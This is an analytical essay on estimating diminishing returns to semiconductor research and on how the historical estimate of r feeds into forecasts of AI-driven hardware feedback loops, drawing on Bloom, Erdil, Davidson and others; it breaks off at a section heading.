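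Joining Nordhaus's figures for 1975 to 2006 to Epoch AI's for 2006 to 2021 gives price-performance growth of 45% a year over 46 years, and an r of 6.4. This is a rough calculation because Nordhaus priced whole computers and Epoch AI priced graphics processors. In late 2005, for example, an Intel processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. Nordhaus calculated that leaving out the parts that do no computing would increase the yearly fall in price over four decades from 45% to 48%, which would raise r by about 0.4.

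Long series must also join different tests of speed, since no single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer. Nordhaus checked his joined index for drift by timing simple additions and multiplications on a personal computer. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person working by hand on this test, and 410 billion times as fast according to the index. Spread over a century and a half, an error of that size has a negligible effect on the annual growth rate.

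The choice of test matters much more over short periods. Nordhaus compared two sets of standard test programs on the same 30 personal computers, sold between December 1998 and November 1999. Performance per dollar grew 24% a year on one set and 38% on the other, which would put r at 3.4 or 5.4. The standard errors were 19 and 22 percentage points, so neither result rules out zero growth. From 1992 to 2002, growth was 52% a year on one of those sets and 62% on his own index, with standard errors of only 2 and 3 points. The two ten-year estimates still give different values of r, 7.4 and 8.9.

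Estimates from earlier studies of graphics processors vary as much as Nordhaus's estimates for different decades. Epoch AI lists doubling times for price-performance from 1.5 to 4.4 years, which would put r anywhere from 6.6 down to 2.3. Small samples explain part of the spread. Epoch AI suspects that one estimate, 1.8 years for 16-bit arithmetic, was unreliable because it rested on only nine data points. It also found errors in the study behind the 1.5-year figure, and the study was later corrected.

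A few extra years of data can change the estimated rate of decline in research productivity substantially, even in a long series. Bloom and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per unit of research effort fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, or about 6.5% a year. It then partly recovered, so by 2014 the total fall since 1970 was only 5-fold, or roughly 3.5% a year.

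## What growth data can and cannot identify

The growth ratio uses only the average growth of the technology and of research over the whole window, but yearly records contain more information. If progress picks up soon after research rises faster than usual, that is evidence about λ, and if progress slows while research keeps growing, that is evidence about β. Erdil and colleagues describe four ways of estimating the idea production function and test them on data from the American economy and from software.

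### Four estimators and the data they need

The growth ratio needs the least data, but it gives only λ/β. Estimating λ, β and θ together requires growth rates and research effort for at least three periods, or at least four if progress also has a random component.

Log-linear regression adds an error term to the logarithmic form of the idea production function, in which ln gA depends on ln A and ln I, to account for whatever the equation doesn't explain.

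For each short period, the economist records the technology's growth rate, its level at the start and the average research input. The regression then finds the values of θ, β and λ that minimize the squared errors. This works only if the technology improves in every period, because the regression uses the logarithm of the growth rate, and zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, which ruled the method out for that series. Longer periods would avoid negative growth rates, but research input changes a lot within a long period, so its average would represent it poorly.

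Maximum likelihood starts from a full model of progress, including random variation, and picks the parameter values that make the observed record most probable. In the version that Erdil and colleagues fit to data, random variation accumulates in proportion to the progress that the equation predicts, so a year with twice the expected progress has twice the variance. The model allows for years of decline and, with a different distribution of random variation, for sudden jumps.

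This method is the most precise of the four when there are plenty of data and the model is right. But the analyst has to choose how to model luck in research. Researchers working at the same time might have independent luck, which would average out in a large workforce, or they might all share the same luck. Erdil and colleagues report that this choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

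Bayesian updating uses the same kind of model but starts with a probability distribution over the parameters and revises it using the data. It can work with a single growth figure, which is too little for regression or maximum likelihood. Erdil and colleagues started with a very wide distribution for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% chance that r lay between 0.03 and 37.5. They then updated on one growth figure for each of four kinds of software, using the number of people who published papers as the research input.

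| Software | Years | Growth ratio | Bayesian estimate of r (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Programs that learn Atari games | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which check whether logical conditions can all hold at once | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

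A single observation greatly narrowed the range of r. The medians are close to the growth ratios, but this only weakly supports the ratio, because Erdil and colleagues chose starting beliefs in which steady exponential growth of both series was the typical case, and they used the ratio formula to set the technology's expected initial growth rate. If a field was far from balanced growth, the Bayesian estimate could therefore be wrong in the same direction as the ratio.

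### Why smooth series hide β and λ

When research and technology both grow steadily, we can estimate only the ratio λ/β, as the earlier example of two industries with identical records showed. To estimate λ and β separately, we need years in which research and technology moved differently, such as when research fell while the technology kept advancing. Statisticians call the lack of such differences collinearity.

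Real series are never perfectly smooth, so departures from the trend provide some information for estimating β and λ separately. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the effective number of observations for this purpose is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between ln A and ln I.

The correlation ρ between American productivity and research effort is 0.974, so 1 − ρ² is 0.051. This makes the standard errors of β and λ about 4.4 times as large as they would be if the two series were uncorrelated. The 67 yearly observations from 1948 to 2014 therefore estimate β and λ only about as precisely as 3 observations would if the series were uncorrelated.

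Collinearity does much less harm to estimates of r, because the errors in λ and β largely cancel in the ratio.

### The test on American productivity

Erdil and colleagues fitted their model by maximum likelihood to the same productivity and research figures that Bloom and colleagues used. The best fit had a λ of 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and a β of 5.42 (standard error 2.51). Dividing λ by β gives an r of 0.25, close to the growth ratio of 0.27.

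They estimated the uncertainty in r by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model, in this case 100 times, to varied versions of the data. In 6 of the refits λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. The standard error of r across all the refits was 17.4. In theory it is infinite, because dividing by an uncertain β can give an enormous number when β is near zero. When they kept only the refits with a positive λ, the median r was 0.25 and the standard error fell to 0.056.

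If λ were zero, research would have no effect on productivity growth. A likelihood-ratio test of this possibility measures how much better the model fits when λ is free to vary than when it is fixed at zero. The p-value was 0.13, so if λ were zero, chance alone would produce an improvement in fit at least this large 13% of the time. The data therefore do not rule out zero at the usual 5% level.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that the figures are only weak evidence that this measure of research affects productivity at all. They believe the result strengthens Guzey and colleagues' objections to the choice of research input, and that a similar criticism applies to the other fields Bloom and colleagues studied, including chips.

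With about three effective observations, the test would probably have missed even a strong effect. The best estimate of λ is 1.6 standard errors above zero but less than half a standard error from 1, the value Bloom and colleagues assumed, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a large one. An r of 0.25 is therefore a good summary only for someone who has other reasons to think research raises productivity.

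### The test on a chess program

Stockfish's developers test proposed changes to the chess program on volunteers' computers. The project's records include 255 measurements of playing strength and a daily count of completed tests. Erdil and colleagues used the test count as the research input and converted playing strength into software efficiency, which measures how much less computing the program needs to play equally well. A gain of 99 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess, counts as a doubling of efficiency.

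Research and progress moved together much less closely here than in the American economy, so the data could separate β from λ. The model also had to allow for jumps, because in 2020 the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions and the program suddenly became much stronger. The best fit had a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. Doubling the number of tests therefore speeds up progress by only about 31%.

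This time the p-value for zero effect was 0.004. Erdil and colleagues also fitted models with and without research to the first 80% of the record and used them to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model with research as under the one without it. They describe this as a slight advantage and warn that other reasonable modeling choices could overturn the finding.

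The fitted r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives a growth ratio of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted r. For software that could improve itself, the fitted r would be below the threshold of 1 and the growth ratio above it.

The ratio is so far off because Stockfish was far from a balanced growth path. With an r of 0.83 and tests growing by 23% a year, efficiency on a balanced path would grow by only 19% a year, and the program's initial efficiency would have reflected about 11 years of testing at the initial rate. Leaving aside random jumps, the fitted values imply that it reflected little more than one year of testing.

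Because so little research had been done before, each year of testing increased the total by a large proportion, even though tests per day grew only moderately. The ratio divides this rapid early progress by the growth in daily tests, so it overstates r. The earlier example of a window that starts just after chip firms double their research staff has the same error on a smaller scale.

A low λ made the error last longer. Even close to the balanced path, the gap between actual and balanced growth would take almost eight years to halve, and the record covers only about ten years. The jump in 2020 matters less, because if it had doubled the program's efficiency overnight, it would account for about 7 of the 55 percentage points of yearly growth.

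Forecasters still use the ratio for AI software. Cunningham and colleagues propose dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, and call this a reasonable benchmark because past progress has been smooth. They do not expect it to hold if AI starts to speed up its own development. Judging from Stockfish, the ratio can also be wrong when people do all the research, if the field is young and λ is low.

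### What carries over to chips

No published paper appears to have fitted the full model to semiconductor data by regression or maximum likelihood. Forecasters who need λ and β for chips rely on estimates from other sources. *GATE* takes an r of 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, from Davidson's 2023 report, and a λ of 0.4 from Stockfish. Dividing 0.4 by 5.2 gives a β of 0.077.

*GATE* then combines this β with the lower λ of 0.14 that it uses for research spending, so the model's long-run return to research spending is 0.14 / 0.077, or 1.8. This is about a third of the initial ratio of 5.2, and none of the steps from 5.2 to 1.8 uses data on chips.

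An error as large as Stockfish's is unlikely for transistor counts. Suppose the ratio of 5.1 were also three times too high, so that the true r was about 1.75, and λ was 0.4. To average 35% growth a year between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts would then have had to grow by about 160% a year at the start and 17% at the end. Their actual growth was far steadier. A lower λ leaves more room for error, as the earlier example with a λ of 0.14 showed.

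The steady growth that makes the estimate of the ratio robust also makes λ nearly impossible to estimate. Bloom and colleagues treat transistor growth as constant, so their figures contain no variation in growth for a regression to explain. A model in which research matters could not fit them better than one in which it has no effect.

Actual transistor counts vary around the trend, but the period has only 44 yearly observations. If the correlation between transistor counts and research were 0.974, as in the data on American productivity, those 44 observations would be about as informative as two in which counts and research were uncorrelated. At 0.99, they would be less informative than one. A test of whether research has any effect on chip progress would probably be inconclusive, even if research had caused all of it.

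Bayesian updating would still work for chips, and the SAT solvers in the table show roughly what it would produce. Solver efficiency doubled every two years, the same rate as transistor counts, while the number of researchers grew by about 8% a year. For the solvers, the method gave a median r of 3.5 and a 90% interval of 1.3 to 6.9. The estimate for chips would probably be somewhat higher, because chip research grew a little more slowly, but its interval would probably be wide too. That interval would cover only uncertainty within the model, not doubts about deflators or which firms to count.

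### Reverse causation

All four estimators treat research as a cause of progress, but progress can also cause research, since firms and volunteers put more effort into a field when it looks promising. If Stockfish's developers ran more tests whenever a new idea opened up easy gains, busy months would coincide with fast progress even if the extra tests did little, and the estimate of λ would be too high. If they ran more tests when progress stalled, the estimate would be too low. Erdil and colleagues did not correct for this reverse causation, and warn that it could overturn their finding that research matters.

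For chips, reverse causation could in principle produce the whole growth ratio. Suppose transistor counts grew by 35% a year whatever firms spent on research, each 5% rise in transistor counts raised chip sales by 1%, and firms always spent the same share of sales on research. Research would then grow by 7% a year and the ratio would be 5, even though research had no effect and the ratio reflected only how spending responds to progress. This case is implausible, because nobody thinks chips would improve without engineers, but growth rates alone cannot rule it out.

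In a milder, more realistic version, spillovers from other fields might raise θ and also attract more spending. If θ rose by about 2% a year and λ were 1, transistor growth of 35% and research growth of 6.8% would imply a β of 0.25 and an r of 4.0 instead of 5.1.

Some kinds of reverse causation do not bias the estimate of r. Suppose chip firms aim to double transistor counts every two years and hire as many researchers as this takes. Research then responds to the difficulty of progress, but the ratio still gives the right r as long as θ is constant, because growth in research exactly offsets the growing difficulty. The data would still not identify λ and β separately, since this policy keeps both series smooth.

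The usual remedy for reverse causation is an instrument, meaning something that changes research and affects progress only through that change. Erdil and colleagues could not find a convincing one for Stockfish. For chips, a government research grant might work if politicians set its size for reasons unrelated to the technology's prospects. Subsidies for chip factories would not work, because they also increase production, which may improve chips by itself.

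Growth in production could also explain the improvement in chips. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage whenever cumulative production doubles, a pattern called Wright's law and often attributed to learning by doing. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used Wright's law to predict the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors. It did only slightly better than a plain time trend, because cumulative production had also grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that the cost of a transistor fell by 50% a year in logs while cumulative production grew by 58%. We cannot tell from these trends whether experience, research or both lowered the cost. To separate experience from other progress,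 *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) studied military products in the Second World War, when the war largely determined demand and production did not simply rise with time. Experience and progress unrelated to production contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If the same were true of chips, research could account for at most about half of their improvement, and r would be no more than about 2.6, but wartime factories are weak evidence about the chip industry.

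## Other forms of the idea production function

The basic equation has one technology, one research input and constant exponents. Other forms can fit the historical chip data about as well, but many of them give a different r. In some, r also depends on how much research is under way or how advanced the technology is.

### The scale of the technology level

The earlier example of an index that is the square of another extends to any power. If B is A raised to the power k, it grows k times as fast as A, and its idea production function is

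gB = k × θ × B^(−β/k) × I^λ

The exponent λ is unchanged, but β is divided by k, so r is multiplied by k.

For example, halving a transistor's width and length lets four times as many fit in the same area, so density grows twice as fast as width shrinks. Intel's density figures gave an r of 3.7, so the same figures expressed as width give 1.9. Under either value, a permanent doubling of research would eventually make transistors 3.6 times narrower and so 13 times denser.

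Both r and its comparison with 1 therefore have meaning only for a stated output measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about AI software, whose technology level "has no natural units". The paper's test for accelerating growth uses λ × η / β, where η is the percentage rise in research input when the technology improves by 1%. Suppose that r is 5 for price-performance and that η is 1, so doubling the computing per dollar doubles the research input. Replacing price-performance with its square raises r to 10 but lowers η to 0.5, so the product is still 5. Comparing r with 1 works only if doubling the chosen measure doubles the research input.

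The assumed size of an idea matters less because it affects only θ. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea adds a fixed percentage, which they call "just a convenient definition". Whether that percentage is 1% or 0.1%, the number of researchers needed per idea rises by the same factor over time.

Percentage growth is a poor measure of progress for some technologies. American life expectancy at birth has risen by a steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so Bloom and colleagues measure the output of medical research in years of life saved instead of as a growth rate. They give no β for health research because it would depend on the units. An economist could turn the steady rise into exponential growth by using 2 to the power of life expectancy as the technology level, but measuring life expectancy in months instead of years would then make that level grow 12 times as fast and r 12 times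 as large. Transistor counts and price-performance avoid this problem because their percentage growth is the same in any unit.

### Spillovers from other fields

Growing spillovers make the growth ratio overstate r, and the model of several research sectors by Davidson and colleagues shows by how much. On a balanced growth path, chip growth includes an extra term for every field that helps:

gA = r × gI + s1 × g1 + s2 × g2 + ...

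Here g1 and g2 are the growth rates of other technologies, such as materials or optics, and each s is the long-run percentage rise in chip technology when the corresponding technology improves by 1%.

Suppose that chips improve by 35% a year, chip research grows by 7% a year, and spillovers supply 10 of the 35 points. Chip research then accounts for the other 25 points, so r is 25 / 7, or 3.6, instead of 5. With λ = 1, an r of 3.6 means a β of 0.28, so the spillover has to raise the productivity of chip researchers by only 2.8% a year to supply the 10 points (2.8 / 0.28 = 10). If spillovers supplied 20 points, r would be 2.1. They would have to supply 28 points to bring r down to 1.

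In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) say the usual estimate holds if chip research has not benefited from other industries. This condition could be looser, since help of a constant size only changes θ. Help that shrank over time would make the usual estimate too low. If fading spillovers had lowered the annual growth rate by 5 points, r would be 40 / 7, or 5.7. Bloom and colleagues consider whether spillovers were larger in the 1970s than later, but know of no evidence that they were. Neither they nor Trammell and Korinek estimate how many of the 35 points of growth came from other industries, so 3.6 illustrates the bias and is not a corrected estimate.

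Better chips also help other fields, which can then help chips. Suppose the 10 points come from a single field that improves by 5% a year, and that chips account for 1.75 of those 5 points. If chip research grows one percentage point faster, chip growth at first rises by 3.6 points. The other field then improves slightly faster, which speeds up chips again, until the total gain reaches about 4.0 points. So even when the spillover is known, the return to chip research is 3.6 if other technologies keep improving at the same rate and 4.0 if they respond to better chips.

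### Researchers and equipment

Chip research needs test wafers, measuring machines and computers as well as engineers. The simplest way to include them is the Cobb-Douglas form, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a fixed power:

I = L^s × E^(1−s)

L is the number of researchers, E is the amount of equipment and other purchased inputs, and s is the researchers' share. A 1% rise in L raises I by s%, so r for researchers alone is s times the r for all inputs together. If firms divide their budgets so that the last dollar spent on each input brings the same gain, s is also the share of the budget spent on researchers' pay.

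*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this form with s = 0.7, because pay makes up about 70% of American research spending. If the total r is 5, then r for researchers alone is 3.5. Doubling both researchers and equipment would eventually make chips 32 times better, but doubling only the researchers would make them 11 times better.

Leaving equipment out of the data has the opposite effect. Suppose researchers grow by 5% a year and equipment by 10%. With s at 0.7, the combined input grows by 6.5%, the total r is 5.4 and r for researchers alone is 3.8. Dividing 35% by the 5% growth in researchers gives 7.0, because this counts the gains from equipment as gains from researchers. The 7.0 still predicts future progress well if equipment keeps growing twice as fast as the workforce, but it greatly overstates the gain from hiring more engineers without adding equipment.

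In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) found that capital equipment accounts for 3% to 20% of research spending in American academic science and engineering, depending on the field. If chip research were similar and the rest of its spending went to researchers, r for researchers alone would be between 4.0 and 4.9. These equipment shares are lower than the 30% implied by the pay figures, probably because materials and outside services are neither pay nor capital equipment.

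Research on deep learning, the method behind most current AI, relies much more on capital. Besiroglu and colleagues compared 136 computer vision models by their accuracy, the computing used to train them and the skill of their creators, inferred from publication records. Doubling the computing was associated with about 11% faster progress, and doubling the skill with about 21%. Their estimates imply that a laboratory should spend 29% to 44% of its budget on computing. If chip research came to depend on computing to the same degree, r for researchers alone would fall to between 2.8 and 3.6, while the total r would stay the same.

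### Inputs that cannot replace each other

The Cobb-Douglas form keeps the researchers' share constant however many researchers there are. That is doubtful if the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while the number of test machines stays the same. A more general form adds the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. As *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains for AI research, labour and computing are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, and the Cobb-Douglas form is the case where σ is exactly 1. With L and E measured relative to today's levels, the equation is

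I = (s × L^ρ + (1−s) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The researchers' share is now s × L^ρ divided by the whole bracket. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the share shrinks as the number of researchers grows. The table starts from a share of 70% and a total r of 5, and keeps equipment fixed. Chip research has no well-known estimate of σ, so the table uses 0.61, the value that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adopts for substitution between tasks in AI research.

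| Researchers compared with today | Research input if σ = 1 | Research input if σ = 0.61 | Researchers' share if σ = 0.61 | r for researchers alone if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 1 | 70% | 3.5 |
| 2 times | 1.6 | 1.6 | 60% | 3.0 |
| 10 times | 5.0 | 3.4 | 35% | 1.7 |
| 100 times | 25 | 5.5 | 11% | 0.5 |

The two forms are almost identical at first. After the number of researchers rises 33-fold, r for researchers falls below 1. Without more equipment, adding researchers cannot raise the research input more than 6.6-fold.

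The record since 1971 probably cannot show which form is right. If researchers and equipment had both grown 18-fold, the researchers' share would still be 70% whatever the value of σ. Estimating σ requires a period in which one input grew much faster than the other. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it for computer vision, where computing has grown much faster than the number of scientists, and found values close to 1. However, their method approximates the equation around σ = 1, so it is least reliable for strong complements. Their estimate also may not apply to chip research, which, unlike vision research, needs cleanrooms and test wafers.

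Two things could soften the bottleneck in chip research. Part of the equipment is computers, which get cheaper as chips improve, so that part would not stay fixed. AI could also take over more of the work that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this by dividing research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α. With unlimited computing, total research can reach at most

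L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers. At a σ of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times L when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times L when it can do 90%. The long-run return in this model is the smaller of two numbers, one for how fast AI becomes cheaper to run and one for how fast it learns to do the remaining tasks. For AI software, the paper estimates them at 1.07 and 3.45, with wide uncertainty. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

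A growth ratio for chips contains no information about the speed of automation, since people did nearly all of the research behind it. It also cannot show whether production experience is a separate bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek suggest that information from real economic activity may be a complement to research, in which case even very many automated researchers would eventually have to wait for it. The results of chip production runs may be information of this kind.

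### A ceiling on parallel research

Even with plenty of equipment, some research has to happen in sequence, because engineers must see the result of one test before they design the next. A constant λ below 1 allows for some duplication, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

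Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research a field can use at once. The ceiling rises as better tools, such as accurate simulators, let people divide and recombine the work. The effective research input is the smaller of the research available and the ceiling. He thinks the research available was usually below the ceiling in the past, so the historical ratio would still measure λ/β correctly.

A boom in spending could reverse this. Suppose r is 5, research growth jumps from 7% to 35% a year and the ceiling rises by only 10% a year. Once the ceiling binds, the balanced growth rate is 5 × 10%, or 50% a year, instead of 175%. The growth ratio would then fall to 50 / 35, or 1.4, even though ideas had not become harder to find.

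The ceiling also affects whether the hardware feedback loop speeds up. At r = 5, each doubling of price-performance takes 15% more research than the last, so progress can accelerate only if the ceiling rises by more than 15% per doubling. If the ceiling rises by less, progress slows down even with unlimited researchers. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out acceleration, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to establish it. He proposes measuring the ceiling for AI research by giving AI agent teams of increasing size the same problem and the same amount of time, and recording the size at which extra agents stop helping.

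Bloom and colleagues raise a related possibility, that λ is lower in the short run than in the long run. Doubling research within a year might cause a lot of duplication, while the same increase spread over decades might cause little. The r estimated from their 43-year record would then be right for gradual growth but would overstate the effect of a sudden expansion.

Trammell and Korinek describe a growth model in which ideas never get harder to find, but extra researchers push growth only towards a fixed maximum. Suppose the maximum for transistor counts was 35% a year and the industry had reached 95% of it in 1971. An 18-fold rise in research would then have raised growth only from about 33% to just under 35%. The ratio would still be about 5, yet doubling research again would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth. The model does not suit price-performance, whose growth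 has varied widely between decades. It is harder to rule out for transistor counts, which have grown steadily.

Growth could also depend on the number of researchers per product. If the number of products rises as fast as the research workforce, each product has as many researchers as before, and the growth ratio will show diminishing returns even if there are none. Bloom and colleagues studied single technologies to avoid this problem. The problem probably matters little for transistor density, because one improvement in manufacturing applies to many kinds of chip, but it could matter for design work, which firms have to repeat for each new product.

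### When β changes

β can change over time, as it did in medical research. Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of cancer research rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell. Measured against all publications on cancer, it was lower in 2006 than in 1975 by a factor of only 1.2. Someone who extrapolated the average rate of decline over that period would have expected productivity to fall very little after 2006, though it had been falling for two decades.

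Chip research could have the same problem if β has risen gradually. Suppose that β rose steadily from 0.1 in 1971 to 0.3 in 2014 and that λ is 1. To keep transistor counts growing by 35% a year, research would have had to grow by 3.5% a year at the start and 10.5% at the end. It would have grown by 7% a year on average, so the growth ratio would still have been 5. But r would already have fallen to 3.3 by 2014. If β kept rising at the same pace, r would average about 2.5 over the next 43 years, and permanently doubling research would make chips about 6 times better, instead of the 32 times implied by a ratio of 5.

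A physical limit can cause a much more sudden change. A simple way to include a limit M is to multiply the growth rate by (1 − A/M), which is close to 1 when A is far below M and falls to zero as A reaches M. If x = A/M is the fraction of the limit reached, the effective β becomes β + x / (1 − x). The table uses a basic β of 0.2 and a λ of 1.

| Fraction of the limit reached | Doublings left | Effective β | r at that point |
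|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.20 | 0.8 |

Almost all of the decline in r happens in the last few doublings. At two years per doubling, a chip industry 13 years from its limit would still have an r close to 5, and its past growth would show hardly any sign of the limit. An r averaged over the preceding decades would overstate what research could still achieve, because nearly all the data would come from before the limit mattered. The decline would start earlier if engineers ran into difficulties well before the limit.

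Automating research could change β and λ too. Trammell and Korinek note that ideas may get harder to find partly because a human brain can consider only small combinations of existing ideas, so β might be lower for large AI systems. λ might also be higher, because extra computing power can be used to build one larger, well-integrated system instead of adding separate researchers who have to coordinate. Both changes would raise r above its historical value.

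A technology can keep improving after one method reaches its limit. Price-performance kept rising after heat stopped processors from switching much faster, because designers turned to parallel calculation. But newer methods have limits too. NVIDIA's move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers alone added about 2.5 to r between 2016 and 2024, with research effort growing 7% a year, and shorter numbers can provide at most one more gain of that size.

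## From the historical estimate to a feedback parameter

The historical ratio measures what chip research achieved while people did it. A forecast of the hardware feedback loop also needs to know how much extra research better chips would supply. Suppose that AI does a share f of chip research, and that doubling price-performance doubles the effective amount of AI labour η times. Each doubling of price-performance then leads to

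r × f × η

further doublings. If this product, the strength of the feedback, is above 1, progress speeds up without any help from a growing human workforce. Only r comes from the historical record. Tom Davidson, alone or with co-authors, has published three forecasts that use an r of about 5 for chips, and they treat f and η quite differently.

### The 2023 takeoff report

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures research input as spending by chip firms and toolmakers, using Bloom and colleagues' narrow series. Davidson extended the series past 2015 and adjusted it for consumer inflation instead of dividing it by wages. The report measures output as FLOP/s per dollar. For the long windows, Davidson took values for only three years (1970, 2008 and 2018) from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra. For graphics processors, he used Epoch AI's trend.

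| Years | r | Growth of price-performance, per year | Growth of cumulative research, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson used the figure for graphics processors, 5.2, as a median estimate of the current r. The true value, he added, could be higher if returns went back to their long-run level, or lower if they had worsened since 2018. The estimate is based on data, but choosing it over 4.3 or 6.7 was a judgement. The last two rows also use the same research growth although they cover different years.

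Davidson used cumulative research because growth in annual spending had slowed to about 4% a year, while the cumulative total was still growing faster. Dividing 28% by that 4% would have given an r of 7. The cumulative measure is better here because research was not growing steadily.

This forecast uses r mostly to estimate how much human spending improves chips, and it models automation separately in a simulation. Davidson guessed that chip research would grow by 17% a year once governments and firms recognised what advanced AI was worth. The guess drew on American defence research, which grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and on research at ASML and NVIDIA, which grew by 17% and 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. With an r of 5.2, price-performance would eventually grow by 88% a year, doubling about every nine months, but cumulative research responds slowly to faster spending growth, so reaching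 this pace would take more than ten years.

In the model, research spending can rise about 35-fold, to $2.5 trillion a year. If r stayed at 5.2, that increase would eventually make chips about 100 million times better per dollar. Davidson avoided this result by lowering r towards zero as chips approach their physical limits.

The model also predicted that price-performance growth would keep slowing during the 2020s, because research spending was growing more slowly than before. So far, growth seems to have sped up instead. Epoch AI puts it at 40% a year since 2023, compared with 28% between 2006 and 2021, although the two series count chips differently. This is only weak evidence against r = 5.2, because research on AI chips has boomed too. Davidson had noted that counting only research on AI chips might have led to the opposite prediction.

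### From 5 to 4 in the 2025 note

In their 2025 note on whether AI progress will accelerate, Davidson and colleagues turned the historical estimate into a feedback parameter in four steps. They described the note as rough and shared it for comments.

| Step | Change | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to all research inputs | | 5 | Davidson's 2023 estimate for graphics processors |
| Count human cognitive labour only | × 0.6 | 3 | Assumed share of research inputs |
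| Better chips also train more capable models | × 2 | 6 | Low end of an earlier estimate by Davidson |
| r falls as the easy improvements run out | about × 2/3 | 4 | Judgement |

The 60% is f in the formula. AI can replace the thinking that goes into chip research, but faster chips do not directly supply more test wafers or measuring machines. The note gives no source for the 60%, but it is close to the 70% share that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* derives from research pay across the American economy. Using 70% would raise the second result to 3.5.

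The estimate of r also depends on the deflator. If pay made up 60% of the budget and rose 1.5 percentage points a year faster than consumer prices, research input grew by about 4.5% a year instead of 5.4%. That would make r 6.2 for all inputs and 3.7 instead of 3 for labour alone.

Treating labour's share as fixed at 60% is safe only for a modest rise in AI labour. With the elasticity of 0.61 from the earlier example and equipment held constant, labour's share would fall from 60% to 10% after a roughly 59-fold rise in effective labour. At that point the product 5 × 0.1 × 2 would equal 1, and progress would stop speeding up. If each doubling of price-performance quadruples effective labour, as the next step assumes, the 59-fold rise would take only about three doublings of price-performance.

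### Counting more capable models

The third step doubles the result from 3 to 6 because better chips increase AI research labour in two ways. When price-performance doubles, a fixed budget can run twice as many AI researchers and train them with twice as much computing. Davidson had earlier estimated that doubling the computing used in training produces between one and two doublings in the useful output of each operation when the model runs. Davidson and colleagues took the lower number, so one doubling of price-performance doubles AI research labour twice. With the higher number, the third step would triple the result to 9.

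Strictly, this step changes η, not r. The return to chip research is still 3 per doubling of labour, but each doubling of price-performance now supplies two doublings of labour. We can't infer from the history of chip research whether η is 1 or 2, because people did that research, and they did not become cleverer when chips improved.

Cunningham and colleagues regard the effect of more capable AI on research effort as the hardest part of the feedback loop to measure. They suggest writing effective AI labour as C^γ × K, where C is capability, K is the compute used to run the AI, and γ measures how much a gain in capability is worth compared with the same proportional gain in compute. Anyone using an η of 2 assumes that the capability gained from doubling training compute is worth as much as doubling K. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating γ with studies of how much AI speeds up research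 from start to finish. Most existing studies instead measure how much more productive AI makes its users.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls it "potentially questionable" to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability. The assumption is more plausible when AI gets cheaper to run, because the same budget then runs more copies.

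*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do. If the available AI labour equals nine times the human workforce, raising that share above 90% adds no research effort until more computing arrives, because the AI labour is already spread so thinly that people are just as useful on the automated tasks. An η of 2 after full automation requires AI researchers to keep getting better at tasks they can already do, and the model leaves out that kind of improvement.

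There is also an argument that η is higher than 2. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's 2023 report points to measurements showing that prediction errors fall faster with training compute for transformers, the design behind current language models, than for LSTMs, an older design. Doubling a transformer's training compute reduces errors about as much as 1.18 doublings do for an LSTM. If future designs continue this pattern, better chips will become more valuable as software improves. Davidson's framework misses this effect because it treats all software progress as a multiplier on compute, as Coefficient Giving, which published the report, explains.

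### The last reduction and the 65%

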